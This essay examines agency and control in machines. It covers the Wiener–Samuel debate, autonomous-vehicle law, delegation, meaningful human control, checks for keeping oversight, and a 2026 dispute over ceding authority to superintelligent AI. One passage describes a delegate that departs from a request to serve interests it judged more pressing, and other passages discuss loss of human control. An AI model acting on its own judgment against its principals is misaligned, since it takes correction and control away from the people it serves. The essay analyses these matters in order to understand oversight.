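Kagan and colleagues classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but combine past and present inputs by a fixed rule. A Class III system changes the rule through its own activity. Kagan and colleagues propose that Class III processing is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They list the classical on/off thermostat under Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat under Class II. Engineers use both names for much the same device, so its class is unclear, but it is not Class III.

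### Whether behavior can settle the matter

Kagan and colleagues also object to inferring agency from behavior alone. If behavior is the only evidence of agency, it becomes the definition, and a good enough imitation counts as agency. Behavior can also make a system seem less capable than it is, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. And two systems can behave alike while working quite differently inside.

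An observer can also mistake a schedule for a choice. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) measured how much difference a system's actions could make to its surroundings in a small simulated world. When an outside schedule drove the changes but the analysis treated the schedule as the system's own action, the measure was one bit, equivalent to a free choice between two options. When the schedule was modeled correctly, the measure was zero. Someone watching a traffic signal without knowing that it runs on a fixed timer could make the same mistake.

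The adaptation test answers part of the objection because it requires an experiment. Changing the effects of a system's actions and observing the result is enough to show that the rock in the pipe doesn't adapt. The test wouldn't distinguish between two systems that adapt in the same way through different mechanisms. That requires examining their internal workings, which is easier with an autopilot than with an animal.

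Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that looking inside a system would produce a single answer either. An observer still has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20°C could be described as having the goal of calling for 20°C. Kagan and colleagues reply that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. Still, Kenton and colleagues accept that their own results depend on which variables are included, and they reached two verdicts on the thermostat because they drew its boundary in two places.

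### Four systems

The thermostat, which has a target but no plan, scores close to 0.5 on the agent/device test. Describing it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put it on the "knife edge" between the two.

An altitude-hold autopilot is similar, though its faults may reveal that it is a device. With proportional control alone, the aircraft in the earlier example flew 20 feet low for as long as the air was sinking. An observer could predict this error from the controller's rule but not from the goal of staying at 35,000 feet, and so would lean toward calling the autopilot a device. Adding the term that accumulates error removes the fault and brings the predictions from the rule and the goal closer again. That term is also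 a memory with a fixed rule, which puts the autopilot in Class II.

Now suppose a mechanic has connected the elevator cables backward. Each correction makes the error larger, but the autopilot keeps correcting in the same direction, so it fails the adaptation test. It copes with gusts and a changing fuel load by applying the same rule to new readings. An autopilot that measured how the aircraft responded and reset its own gain would pass the test for changes it could detect this way.

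An adaptive signal network senses traffic at many junctions and adjusts the green times. If it keeps total delay low, the agent description has the advantage, as it did for AlphaGo, because the goal is much shorter to state than the thousands of timings that serve it. If each signal just stays green while cars keep arriving, the device description is also short. The adaptation test could be applied by supposing that roadworks halve the number of cars that get through in each second of green. A network that converts car counts into green times by a fixed formula will keep using that formula. A network that re-estimates the flow and recalculates will pass the test for this change but may fail it for a more unusual one. It might also compute timings for the next few minutes and then carry them out, which would be an intention in a very thin sense. Giving ambulances priority by a fixed rule would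 not meet Ferreira's requirement of weighing what matters.

The disagreements are sharpest over present-day AI agents. A coding agent asked to repair a program, for example, lists the steps, runs commands and revises the list when a step fails. "It is trying to repair the program" is a far shorter description than one of its trained network, so the agent/device test should strongly favor "agent". Its list of steps represents a plan and guides what it does next, which satisfies the working definition of an intention. A list of steps alone doesn't meet Dung's higher standard for acting for reasons.

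Whether the coding agent passes the adaptation test depends on what counts as adapting. If someone tells the agent that the command for saving a file now deletes it, the agent can choose another command, so its behavior adapts. But its trained network may not have changed, and if that network is the policy, it is the kind of frozen policy that Kenton and colleagues generally exclude. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same test but count the use of context as a form of adaptation. They credit language models with a degree of "functional agency" and exclude the thermostat.

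| System | Agent/device test | Adaptation test, designers left out | Class III? | Ferreira's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About 0.5 | Fails | No | Below |
| Altitude hold | About 0.5, or lower if its rule's faults show | Fails | No | Below |
| Adaptive signal network | Higher if it keeps delay low in complex traffic | Passes for changes it can estimate | Only if it revises its own rule | Below if its priorities are fixed |
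| AI agent with multi-step plans | Close to 1 | Passes on its behavior, fails on its frozen network | Depends on the same choice | Meets it |

Ferreira classifies a coding agent working for a developer as a delegated agent, one that acts on someone else's behalf. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives. This objection is about where a system's goals come from, so it would still apply if the system became better at reaching them. Miehling and colleagues require only that a system be free to choose how it pursues a given goal. The two groups could agree on every fact about the coding agent and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they differ on whether an agent's goals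 must be its own.

### Sentience

A surgical patient paralyzed by a drug can still be awake and in pain. Such a patient is plainly sentient but produces no behavior, so the agent/device test stays at its starting value of 0.5 and the adaptation test has no actions to examine. A high score does not directly measure feeling either, because the tests measure only what a system does, how it processes information, or how it would respond to a change.

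Researchers use other criteria for feeling in machines. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) considers an artificial agent that has several needs and whose states are good or bad from its own point of view. The agent has to infer which need is most pressing, and it can get this wrong. The paper argues that such an agent could have subjective experiences. The possibility of error can't be enough, because a thermostat with a faulty sensor also registers the wrong temperature. The argument depends on whether such needs, handled in this way, are feelings, which the agent's behavior alone cannot show.

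*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) asks instead whether the consequences of what a system does become part of the organization that produces its later responses. A thermostat fails this test because replacing it with an equivalent unit wouldn't interrupt any such history. The theory doesn't exclude simple systems as such. It predicts that a bacterium or an engineered controller that met all the theory's conditions would have a minimal form of experience, even if it had no plans.

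## Whether control requires a will

In May 1960, *Science* published Wiener's article warning that being able to stop a machine is not enough. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied that September. He objected that a machine has no will. Many people have a similar doubt about autopilots, because it seems odd that something that wants nothing could control anything.

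### The 1960 exchange

Wiener argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, which people often took to mean that a machine always remains subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it does.

His main evidence was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move by adding up features such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to calculate from the record of past games which weights would have best separated the wins from the losses, and then uses those weights when it resumes play.

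Suppose a program scores each move on two features, the pieces it captures (weight 10) and the moves the program will have open afterward (weight 1). Move A captures a piece and leaves 5 moves open, so it scores 15. Move B captures nothing and leaves 11 open, so it scores 11, and the program plays A. After reviewing its games, the program raises the second weight to 2. Now A scores 20 and B scores 22, so the program plays B. The programmer did not choose the new weight and might think B is a blunder.

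Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could be markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He acknowledged that the machines could consider only a rigid list of features and were clumsy in the endgame, when the board is nearly empty and a different strategy is needed. But their tactics could be unforeseen, and their designers no longer effectively understood many of the steps leading to a move.

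Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's reply, which is that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believed otherwise, he wrote, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

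The worked example supports Samuel more than it may first appear to. The programmer decided that mobility should count, wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, and made winning the standard of success. The new weight follows from those decisions and the record of games. If the programmer had reversed one sign in the learning rule, the program would have learned to lose just as persistently, so it is hard to find anything in it that prefers winning.

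Wiener can grant all of this, because his argument does not need the machine to have a will. Even if the output follows strictly from what the programmer put in, the programmer may have no idea what it will be and can still lose the game. Similarly, the axioms of geometry contain every theorem that follows from them, but people who accept the axioms can still find a theorem surprising.

Samuel and Wiener agreed about wills more than their exchange suggests. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's 1952 view that the machine's dangers came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. Samuel called that conclusion still valid, though he described Wiener's later writing as almost paranoid about automation. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was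 definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness", a human failing.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed more clearly about what happens when people hand a task to such a machine. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that people should, in all justice, delegate some problems to machines. Wiener compared the delegator to a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely subservient, and he thought no slave could be both. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who is enslaved to a less intelligent Roman and ends up directing his master's actions.

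The comparison is imperfect because the philosopher has wishes and a reason to resent the master, while Samuel argues that a machine has neither. But if the Roman cannot follow the accounts and signs whatever the philosopher prepares, the philosopher's judgment determines what the Roman does. Someone who cannot check a program's output is in much the same position, even if the program has no wishes.

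### The argument against machine control

Samuel's reply suggests an argument that he did not set out in this form:

1. Whatever controls something sets its own goals.
2. An autopilot sets no goals.
3. So the autopilot does not control the aircraft, and its designers or users do.

Similar reasoning still has defenders, including Formosa and colleagues in their case against genuine agency in current AI systems.

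Some of the argument's appeal may come from the word "machine". *Can Machines Think* quotes an Oxford English Dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will". By that definition no machine can have a will, but only because of what the word means. We would have to find out whether a device had a will before calling it a machine, so we would learn nothing new about it by using the word. The same entry also applies the word to people who act merely from habit or in obedience to a rule.

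### Whether a controller must set its own goals

A captain sets a course of 270 degrees, and a sailor steers the ship, turning the wheel to bring the bow back whenever waves push it to one side. The sailor clearly controls the ship's heading, although the captain chose it. People often regulate toward goals that others set. The airline pilots in the earlier example were holding a height that an air traffic controller had assigned them. One military definition that Chin and colleagues quote even includes the responsibility for implementing orders or directives in a commander's control.

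A defender of the argument can reply that the sailor is still a person with goals, who could refuse the order. On this version, a controller must be able to set goals, even if it did not set the one it is pursuing. But if an automatic steering system replaced the sailor and made the same corrections, the ship would hold its heading equally well. The sailor's ability to refuse does not help hold the heading while the sailor obeys, and if the sailor refuses, the ship leaves the captain's course.

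The ability to refuse matters for judgment and responsibility rather than for control. A sailor who sees rocks ahead may object, and we can blame a sailor who sees them and steers on. These are good reasons to want a person at the wheel, but a ship can hold its heading without judgment or responsibility.

The first premise is true under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which requires both setting goals and achieving them. But the conclusion then means only that an autopilot does not do both, and it could still do one of them very well. The premise is false in the engineers' sense of control, because a device can regulate without a will. People usually mean regulation when they say that an autopilot is controlling an aircraft.

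Dennett takes a middle position, on which a controller must be an agent of sorts, with a goal and enough sensitivity to act on it, but need not have a conscious will. He finds simple self-control in bacteria and ants, and says it needs no consciousness "unless we want to call automatic elevators conscious". An elevator registers which buttons people have pressed, tracks which floor it has reached, and stops where someone is waiting.

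This position still excludes the river, which has no goal even in this thin sense. But "of sorts" leaves the boundary vague. The thermostat scored about 0.5 on the agent/device test, so it could be called either a very slight agent or no agent at all. It would regulate the room's temperature equally well in either case, which is a reason not to make control depend on whether it is an agent.

### Whether machines set goals

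The second premise is true of altitude hold, if we ignore the pitch targets that one of its loops passes to another. It is harder to accept for a machine that fills in more of the plan. Suppose a company tells its routing software to have 40 parcels delivered by 6 p.m. The software calculates that the van will need charging and schedules it to reach the depot by noon, a target nobody gave it. It adjusts the morning's route to meet that target, and drops the target if the battery is fuller than expected.

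Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fits this case well. If the company cancels the deliveries, the noon target no longer applies. But most of a human driver's targets at work are also subsidiary. Unlike the machine, the driver also has wants that do not come from the job, such as getting home for dinner, and these can conflict with it. So the defensible form of the premise is that machines set no goals except those they derive from goals people gave them.

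Even in this form, the premise was easier to defend for Samuel's program than it is for many later ones. In 1959 there were two broad approaches to machine learning. One started with a randomly connected network and trained it by reward and punishment. The other, which Samuel thought much more efficient, built a highly organized system designed to learn only certain things. A person chooses every feature that counts in an organized system, whereas people training a network choose the data and the standard of success, and training determines what the network responds to. Samuel's description of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance" therefore covers much less of a trained network.

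Chin and colleagues challenge the premise more directly, since they are willing to count an AI system as an entity that sets goals. They compare it to a company, which can "want" to maximize shareholder value although it probably feels nothing. They allow that the same system can also be a tool that someone else is using.

The comparison with companies supports only part of this. A company may not be conscious, but the people on its board are, and they make the decisions. So the example shows that an entity can set goals without being conscious itself, but not that goals can be set where nobody is conscious. For that, Chin and colleagues rely on defining goal-setting by what a system does. This seems reasonable for their purpose, which is to work out who can achieve what, but someone who thinks a real goal must matter to its owner will not accept it.

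Such a person still has to explain what makes a goal one's own. A goal doesn't need to lack an outside source, because human goals have outside sources too. Evolution gave people hunger, and many of their ambitions come from parents and teachers. Samuel would probably reply that this treats the human will as an illusion, but that doesn't follow. On Dennett's view, people can control themselves whether or not the world is deterministic, so a goal with a complete causal history may still belong to the person who has it.

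A more promising standard is a system's present ability to evaluate and revise its goals. A medical student whose parents chose the career can compare it with others and give it up. Altitude hold cannot compare its target of 35,000 feet with other altitudes or reject it. A coding agent falls between the two, since it can abandon one way of repairing a program and try another but normally keeps the assignment. By this standard, the premise is true of simple devices and only partly true of systems that plan. Whether it is true of a particular system depends on how far up its chain of goals the system can make revisions, which researchers can investigate without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

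### Whether the designers are in control instead

Even if both premises are true, they do not show that someone else controls the aircraft when the autopilot does not. There may be nobody who controls it, just as nobody controls the shape of a river valley. The designers and users control the aircraft only if they themselves meet the standard for control.

The pilots usually meet this condition. They chose the altitude or accepted it, they can see whether the aircraft is holding it, and they can enter another. They control the altitude by means of the autopilot. This is consistent with the claim that the autopilot regulates the altitude, just as the captain can control the ship's course while the sailor controls its heading. Chin and colleagues recommend always asking who is in control and at what level, and here the answers for different levels are compatible.

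The case for saying that the designers are in control is weaker. The engineer who wrote the altitude-hold rule may have retired or died. The rule still helps cause every elevator movement on tonight's flights, but the engineer cannot observe or correct those flights, like Dennett's shooter after the bullet has left the rifle. The engineer does deserve credit for foresight. If the engineer intended aircraft to stay near their set altitudes, that intention succeeds in nearly all conditions, which is a high degree of control on Shepherd's measure. This credit extends only to outcomes the engineer intended, but a general intention about altitudes covers a great many flights.

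The learning program is different because its programmer may have intended none of its particular moves. Suppose the programmer plays against it and wants to win. The program's moves all follow from code the programmer wrote, and every good one makes the programmer's position worse. If the programmer controlled those moves during the game, the programmer would make the program blunder in order to win.

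Wiener returned to this situation in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he names Samuel's checkers program and asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature. His models are the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil contends with God although God made him. The Devil seems to derive all his power to act from God, so the contest looks absurdly unequal. Wiener concludes that the conflict is real only if God is not absolutely omnipotent and could lose. An inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a limited creator of this kind.

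Samuel's side has a good answer available, which is that the programmer wanted a strong player and got one. The programmer tests the program, finds its weaknesses, changes the code and tests it again. That is a feedback loop, and it may give the programmer excellent control over how well the program plays. It gives the programmer no control over which move comes next in tonight's game. A programmer who could not tell a brilliant move from a faulty one would not know when to intervene, even with a hand on the switch. (Wiener also had an argument from the speed of machines, which would apply even to a programmer who could tell the difference.)

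A programmer may be the source of all the intentions behind a machine's moves, as Samuel held, and still not control the moves. Control also requires being able to foresee or correct them, and Wiener seems right that a programmer can lose both abilities without the machine acquiring a will.

### What two legal texts call control and driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two conditions for a vehicle to be traveling "autonomously". The vehicle's equipment, and not an individual, must be controlling it, and no individual may be monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. "Control" here means control of the vehicle's motion. The Act thus describes equipment as controlling a car without requiring the equipment to have a will. It also separates control from supervision, so a car that steers itself while someone watches, ready to take the wheel,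 is not traveling autonomously.

Under section 44 of the same law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offense, or would lead to a penalty charge, had an individual been in control. Anyone applying this test must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary individual's mental state, so offenses that require proof of the driver's intent don't count. If a vehicle commits an infraction, the government may suspend or withdraw its authorization.

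Some of these vehicles will have a user-in-charge, whom Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but "is not controlling it". The law still treats this person as the driver, but protects them from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, though not for an unpaid toll. The protection generally ends if the vehicle has asked the person to take over and the time allowed for this has run out. The law firm SHMA noted in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that these provisions were not yet in force.

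The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2016) interpreted "driver" to mean the self-driving system in a car that Google was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google had asked how safety standards written for human drivers would apply to the car. The standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and Google's car would have no such occupant. NHTSA reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" is doing the driving.

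Some rules were easier to apply to an automated driver than others. NHTSA accepted that the system would not need a driver's seat. It read a rule about reflections that might be visible to the driver as a rule about reflections into the system's "eyes" (NHTSA's quotation marks). But the brake standard required a foot control, and NHTSA observed that the system had neither feet nor hands. Calling the system the driver did not remove that requirement, and the agency would have to make a new rule to change it.

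Both texts are evidence against the idea that "the equipment controls the car" is a contradiction or a mere figure of speech, because careful drafters used such language in rules that have to be applied to real vehicles. But the texts cannot settle whether control requires a will, because their definitions serve particular purposes. The British definition covers only the motion of a vehicle, and NHTSA limited its interpretation to the facts in Google's letter. Lawmakers may define "driver" in whatever way makes the rules work, and the UK and US texts applied the term to different parties.

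We also cannot infer who is in control from who is responsible. An owner may have to pay when a dog bites someone, even though the owner did not control the bite. The British law requires a company or other body to take general responsibility for whether each authorized vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. That body must be of good repute and good financial standing. These requirements make sense for whoever must answer for a crash, but they have no bearing on what is steering the vehicle. If the vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator may also be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

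Responsibility stayed with the manufacturers in the United States too. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Anthony Foxx, then the transportation secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met federal standards. In its letter, NHTSA classed the driver as an item of motor vehicle equipment.

Ten years later, the agency was proposing rules that avoid the question of who the driver is. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed exempting vehicles "without manually operated driving controls" from the standards for windshield wipers and defrosters, because they exist to give a human driver a clear view. In June, it proposed removing the brake standard's requirement for a hand or foot control in vehicles that no human will ever operate. Under the March proposal, manufacturers would still have to keep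 their vehicles free of unreasonable safety risks, and a failure to clear an obstructed sensor could count as a safety defect.

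## Delegating, ceding and losing control

People delegate a task when they have another person or a device do it but keep the power to set its goal and to take the task back. They cede control when they give the task away and keep neither power. Passengers in a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal fall between the two, because they choose where the car goes but cannot take over the driving. People can also lose control without giving it to anyone, as when a model aircraft's radio link fails.

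### The control paradox

People often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that the technology is taking control away from them. Ezio Di Nucci (2020) calls this pattern the control paradox, in a book of the same name. Di Nucci sees something similar in politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better, but some then feel disempowered. This feeling may be one source of populism.

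*Who's Afraid of Robots?*, an earlier chapter by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), treats the paradox as only apparent, because control is a capacity and controlling is an activity. A guard who watches a bank's entrance all night while robbers get in from underneath is controlling without having control. Conversely, most adults have control over their steps without paying attention to them.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio conclude that handing over an activity need not reduce control and may increase it. Their main example is a corridor where the lights come on when someone walks in. The staff no longer flip a switch, so they have given up direct control, in the sense of doing the task and attending to it themselves. But they wanted light when they needed it and no wasted electricity, and the sensor achieves both more reliably than people who might forget to use a switch.

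This seems right as long as the staff go on wanting what the sensor provides. To use illustrative numbers, suppose that people working the switch by hand get the light they want on 80% of evenings, and that the sensor succeeds on 98% of the evenings when they want its usual behavior. On other evenings they want the corridor dark while people walk through it, perhaps for a slide show. If there is no switch, the sensor fails on all of those, so

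**success rate = 0.98 × (1 − share of evenings when the staff want something else)**

If the staff want something else on 5% of evenings, they get what they want 93% of the time, well above the 80% they managed by hand. If they want something else on 30% of evenings, the rate is 69%, so they had more control before. The sensor and the manual method break even at about 18%. Without an override switch, the sensor gives the staff more control over one fixed target but takes away their control over the alternatives. If they have a switch that overrides the sensor and use it as reliably as they used the old one, the rate is about 93% even at 30%, because they have an 80% chance of getting what they want on the unusual evenings.

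Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think the staff control the lights, even without a switch, if a department meeting chose the system and a later meeting could reverse the choice. If university administrators imposed the system and the staff have no say, the staff do not control the lights, even if they like the system. For military drones, though, a meeting is not enough. A political leader who approved autonomous drones and has no shut-down button may be responsible for what they do, but no longer controls them.

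The difference is probably speed and reversibility. Unwanted lighting wastes a little electricity before the next meeting, while a drone can kill someone within seconds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) likewise argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, need stricter safeguards than tasks such as drafting an email.

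Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also say that direct control is better when the routine guiding the delegated behavior may conflict with the delegator's broader goals, or when an outsider may take over the delegate and turn it against the delegator. In both cases the delegate can work perfectly and still leave the delegator with less control. They add that when people automate a task because of commercial pressure, there is less reason to expect any gain in control.

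### Kinds of delegation

A taxi passenger who dictates every turn keeps most of the decisions, while one who only asks to be at the station by eight hands most of them to the driver. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these closed and open delegation in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. They argue that open delegation is often unavoidable, because the passenger does not know which streets are blocked and the driver can find out.

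Open delegation can lead to surprises. A driver might take an unfamiliar route because the usual one is closed, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call critical help. A driver who thinks the passenger looks dangerously ill might go to a hospital instead. This is hyper-critical help, in which the delegate serves an interest the delegator had not considered and doesn't fully deliver what was requested. In their view, a more intelligent and independent delegate can solve more problems but is also more likely to do something the delegator did not expect.

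tsvibt classifies delegation by what the delegator sets. In criterial delegation, one sets a criterion that the delegate applies when it controls other things, as when a house hunter tells a search program to return only homes with two bedrooms. Goal delegation is the case in which the criterion is an outcome for the delegate to bring about, such as reaching the station by eight. It requires a delegate that can have targets and has some range of ways to pursue them, so it is doubtful whether setting a thermostat qualifies.

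Control can also pass along a chain. A general controls what privates do by controlling how their commander directs them. Some contributions to a chain give no control over its result. tsvibt's example is a program that speeds up another piece of code. The faster code computes the same things as before, so the optimizer has hardly influenced what the code does.

Long chains of delegation tend to lose some of the original intention. If each link passes on an instruction faithfully 95% of the time, and the errors are independent and never corrected, the instruction survives three links 86% of the time and ten links only 60%. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to matter as AI agents delegate to one another. They use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organizations, for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. When every agent in a chain has a wide zone,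 a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom before any of them questions it. They want agents to query ambiguous requests, which would add some feedback to the chain.

Delegation in an even looser sense needs no instruction. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. For example, a household may leave its porch light off because a streetlamp comes on at dusk. The household wants the path lit, believes the lamp can and will light it in time, and prefers to leave the job to the lamp. Weak delegation involves no request or agreement, and the delegate need not know about the arrangement or be able to know anything. In strict delegation, the delegate accepts the task and commits itself to doing it.

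If the town starts turning its lamps off at midnight, the household's path goes dark, though nobody has broken a promise. The household never controlled the lamp's schedule, so under the stricter definition used here it was relying on the lamp, not delegating to it. The household could still take back the job of lighting the path by turning on the porch light.

### Meaningful human control

A soldier might have to approve each strike that a weapon proposes, with two seconds to decide and no idea how the weapon picked its target. Few would call that control, even though a person is involved. Such worries led to the notion of meaningful human control, a term that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes more generally that adding a person does not guarantee effective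 control, particularly over systems that operate far faster than people can.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. *Meaningful human control* (2021) states the tracking condition, which is that the combined system of people and machines should respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition is that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

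A system can meet one condition without the other. A fixed-timer traffic signal satisfies tracing if its engineer understands it completely and is ready to answer for it, but it fails tracking because it will keep an ambulance waiting at an empty junction. A trained network might satisfy tracking, at least for now, by giving way to ambulances and waiting for slow pedestrians, but it fails tracing if nobody understands it well enough to know when it will stop doing so.

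Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasizes whether the system's behavior changes with people's reasons, whereas control engineering emphasizes the causal link between a controller and what it controls. The standard is still demanding. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven held that weapons would have to distinguish civilians from fighters and recognize civilians who only seem to be taking part in armed resistance. They concluded that a robot able to start an attack unsupervised in such surroundings would not be under meaningful human control.

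Whose reasons the system should track is harder to settle. A late driver has a reason to speed, and people crossing the road have a reason to want the car to slow down. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the view that the system should track the reasons that ought to move people, not just those that happen to move its user. On this view, the car need not speed just because its driver is late. But if anything that makes the world better is a reason for everyone, then tracking such reasons does not identify any particular person as the one in control. A car that responded perfectly to these reasons might satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody could redirect it. Showing that someone is in control therefore depends heavily on the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand and answer for the car but not to be able to stop it.

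### Scales of automation

Engineers often describe handing over a task as a series of levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. In a version Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1, suggests one action at level 4, and carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports what it did. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

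SAE International, an engineering society, classifies the automation of cars from level 0 to level 5. A level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 system controls both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 car doesn't need a person on standby within the conditions it was designed for, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere a human could. Most driverless taxis are level 4 because they operate only within a limited area.

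These scales help determine who should be watching the road, but they leave out who sets the goal. SAE's definition of the driving task excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip, so a taxi that goes wherever the passenger asks and one that takes its passengers to a store of the company's choosing could both be level 4. A level 4 car also may or may not have a steering wheel, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to take over. Sheridan's scale covers more of the relationship because it includes vetoes and reports, but it does not indicate whether people could stop using the computer next year.

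### Four checks

Controlling something takes a target, information about how things are going, and a response that arrives soon enough to matter. A person who delegates a task keeps control of it only by retaining some hold on each of these, and the definition of delegation adds the power to take the task back. That gives four checks:

1. Can people set the goal and change it?
2. Can they see what is happening?
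3. Can they override the system in time?
4. Can they take the task back?

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a delegator can check the result of a delegated task, ask a third party to check it, leave the checking to the delegate, or let nobody check. Leaving it to the delegate is the convenient choice, but then the delegator will learn of a failure only if the delegate notices and reports it.

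An override must also take effect. Liu and Xu describe a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program. If the program's design prevents the doctor's correction from changing the result, formal authority gives the doctor little control. Taking a task back, unlike overriding the system, means doing without it afterward. That requires another way to do the task, which may be missing if people have lost the skill or come to depend on the system.

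An ordinary cruise control passes all four checks easily. The driver chooses the speed, can read it on the speedometer, and can cancel the system with a tap on the brake and go back to using the gas pedal. Even so, the third check depends on the driver's attention. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph) when a stopped truck comes into view 120 meters ahead. Braking at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs about 56 meters to stop, so

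**longest reaction time = (120 − 56) ÷ 30 ≈ 2.1 seconds**

With equally good brakes, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops about 19 meters short of the truck, while one who takes 5 seconds to look up from a phone and understand the situation hits the truck before touching the pedal.

In a driverless taxi, passengers can enter a destination, watch the route on a screen and press a button to make the car pull over. The company's staff monitor the fleet and can advise or stop a car remotely. The passengers have a fair amount of control over the trip and almost none over the driving, but this is also true in a taxi with a human driver, so automation has changed little for them. The larger change is that a company has taken the driver's place.

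| Check | Driver with cruise control | Taxi passenger | Taxi company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Chooses the speed | Chooses the destination | Chooses the service area and how the cars should drive |
| See what is happening | Sees the road and the speed | Sees the road and the route, but not why the car acts as it does | Receives data from the fleet |
| Override in time | Yes, if attentive | Can request a stop, but not an emergency maneuver | Within minutes, but not within a second |
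| Take the task back | At once | Can get out, but cannot drive | Can withdraw the fleet, but needs drivers and suitable cars to replace it |

If a child runs in front of a driverless car, nobody outside it can react in time. For that second, people have ceded control of the car. A shooter likewise cedes control of a bullet once it leaves the rifle, although the car can still correct its course. Over days or months, the company can change the software or withdraw the cars, so on that timescale it has only delegated the driving. Whether someone has delegated or ceded a task can therefore depend on the timescale as well as on the person.

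### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that rival executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees think humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely.

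Supporters of handing control to AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less. Similarly, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, they think refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which the writer Scott Alexander goes further. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned with them, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

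Critics reply that good results are not enough. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer a cure for cancer in exchange for all future agency and control. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after such a handover, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

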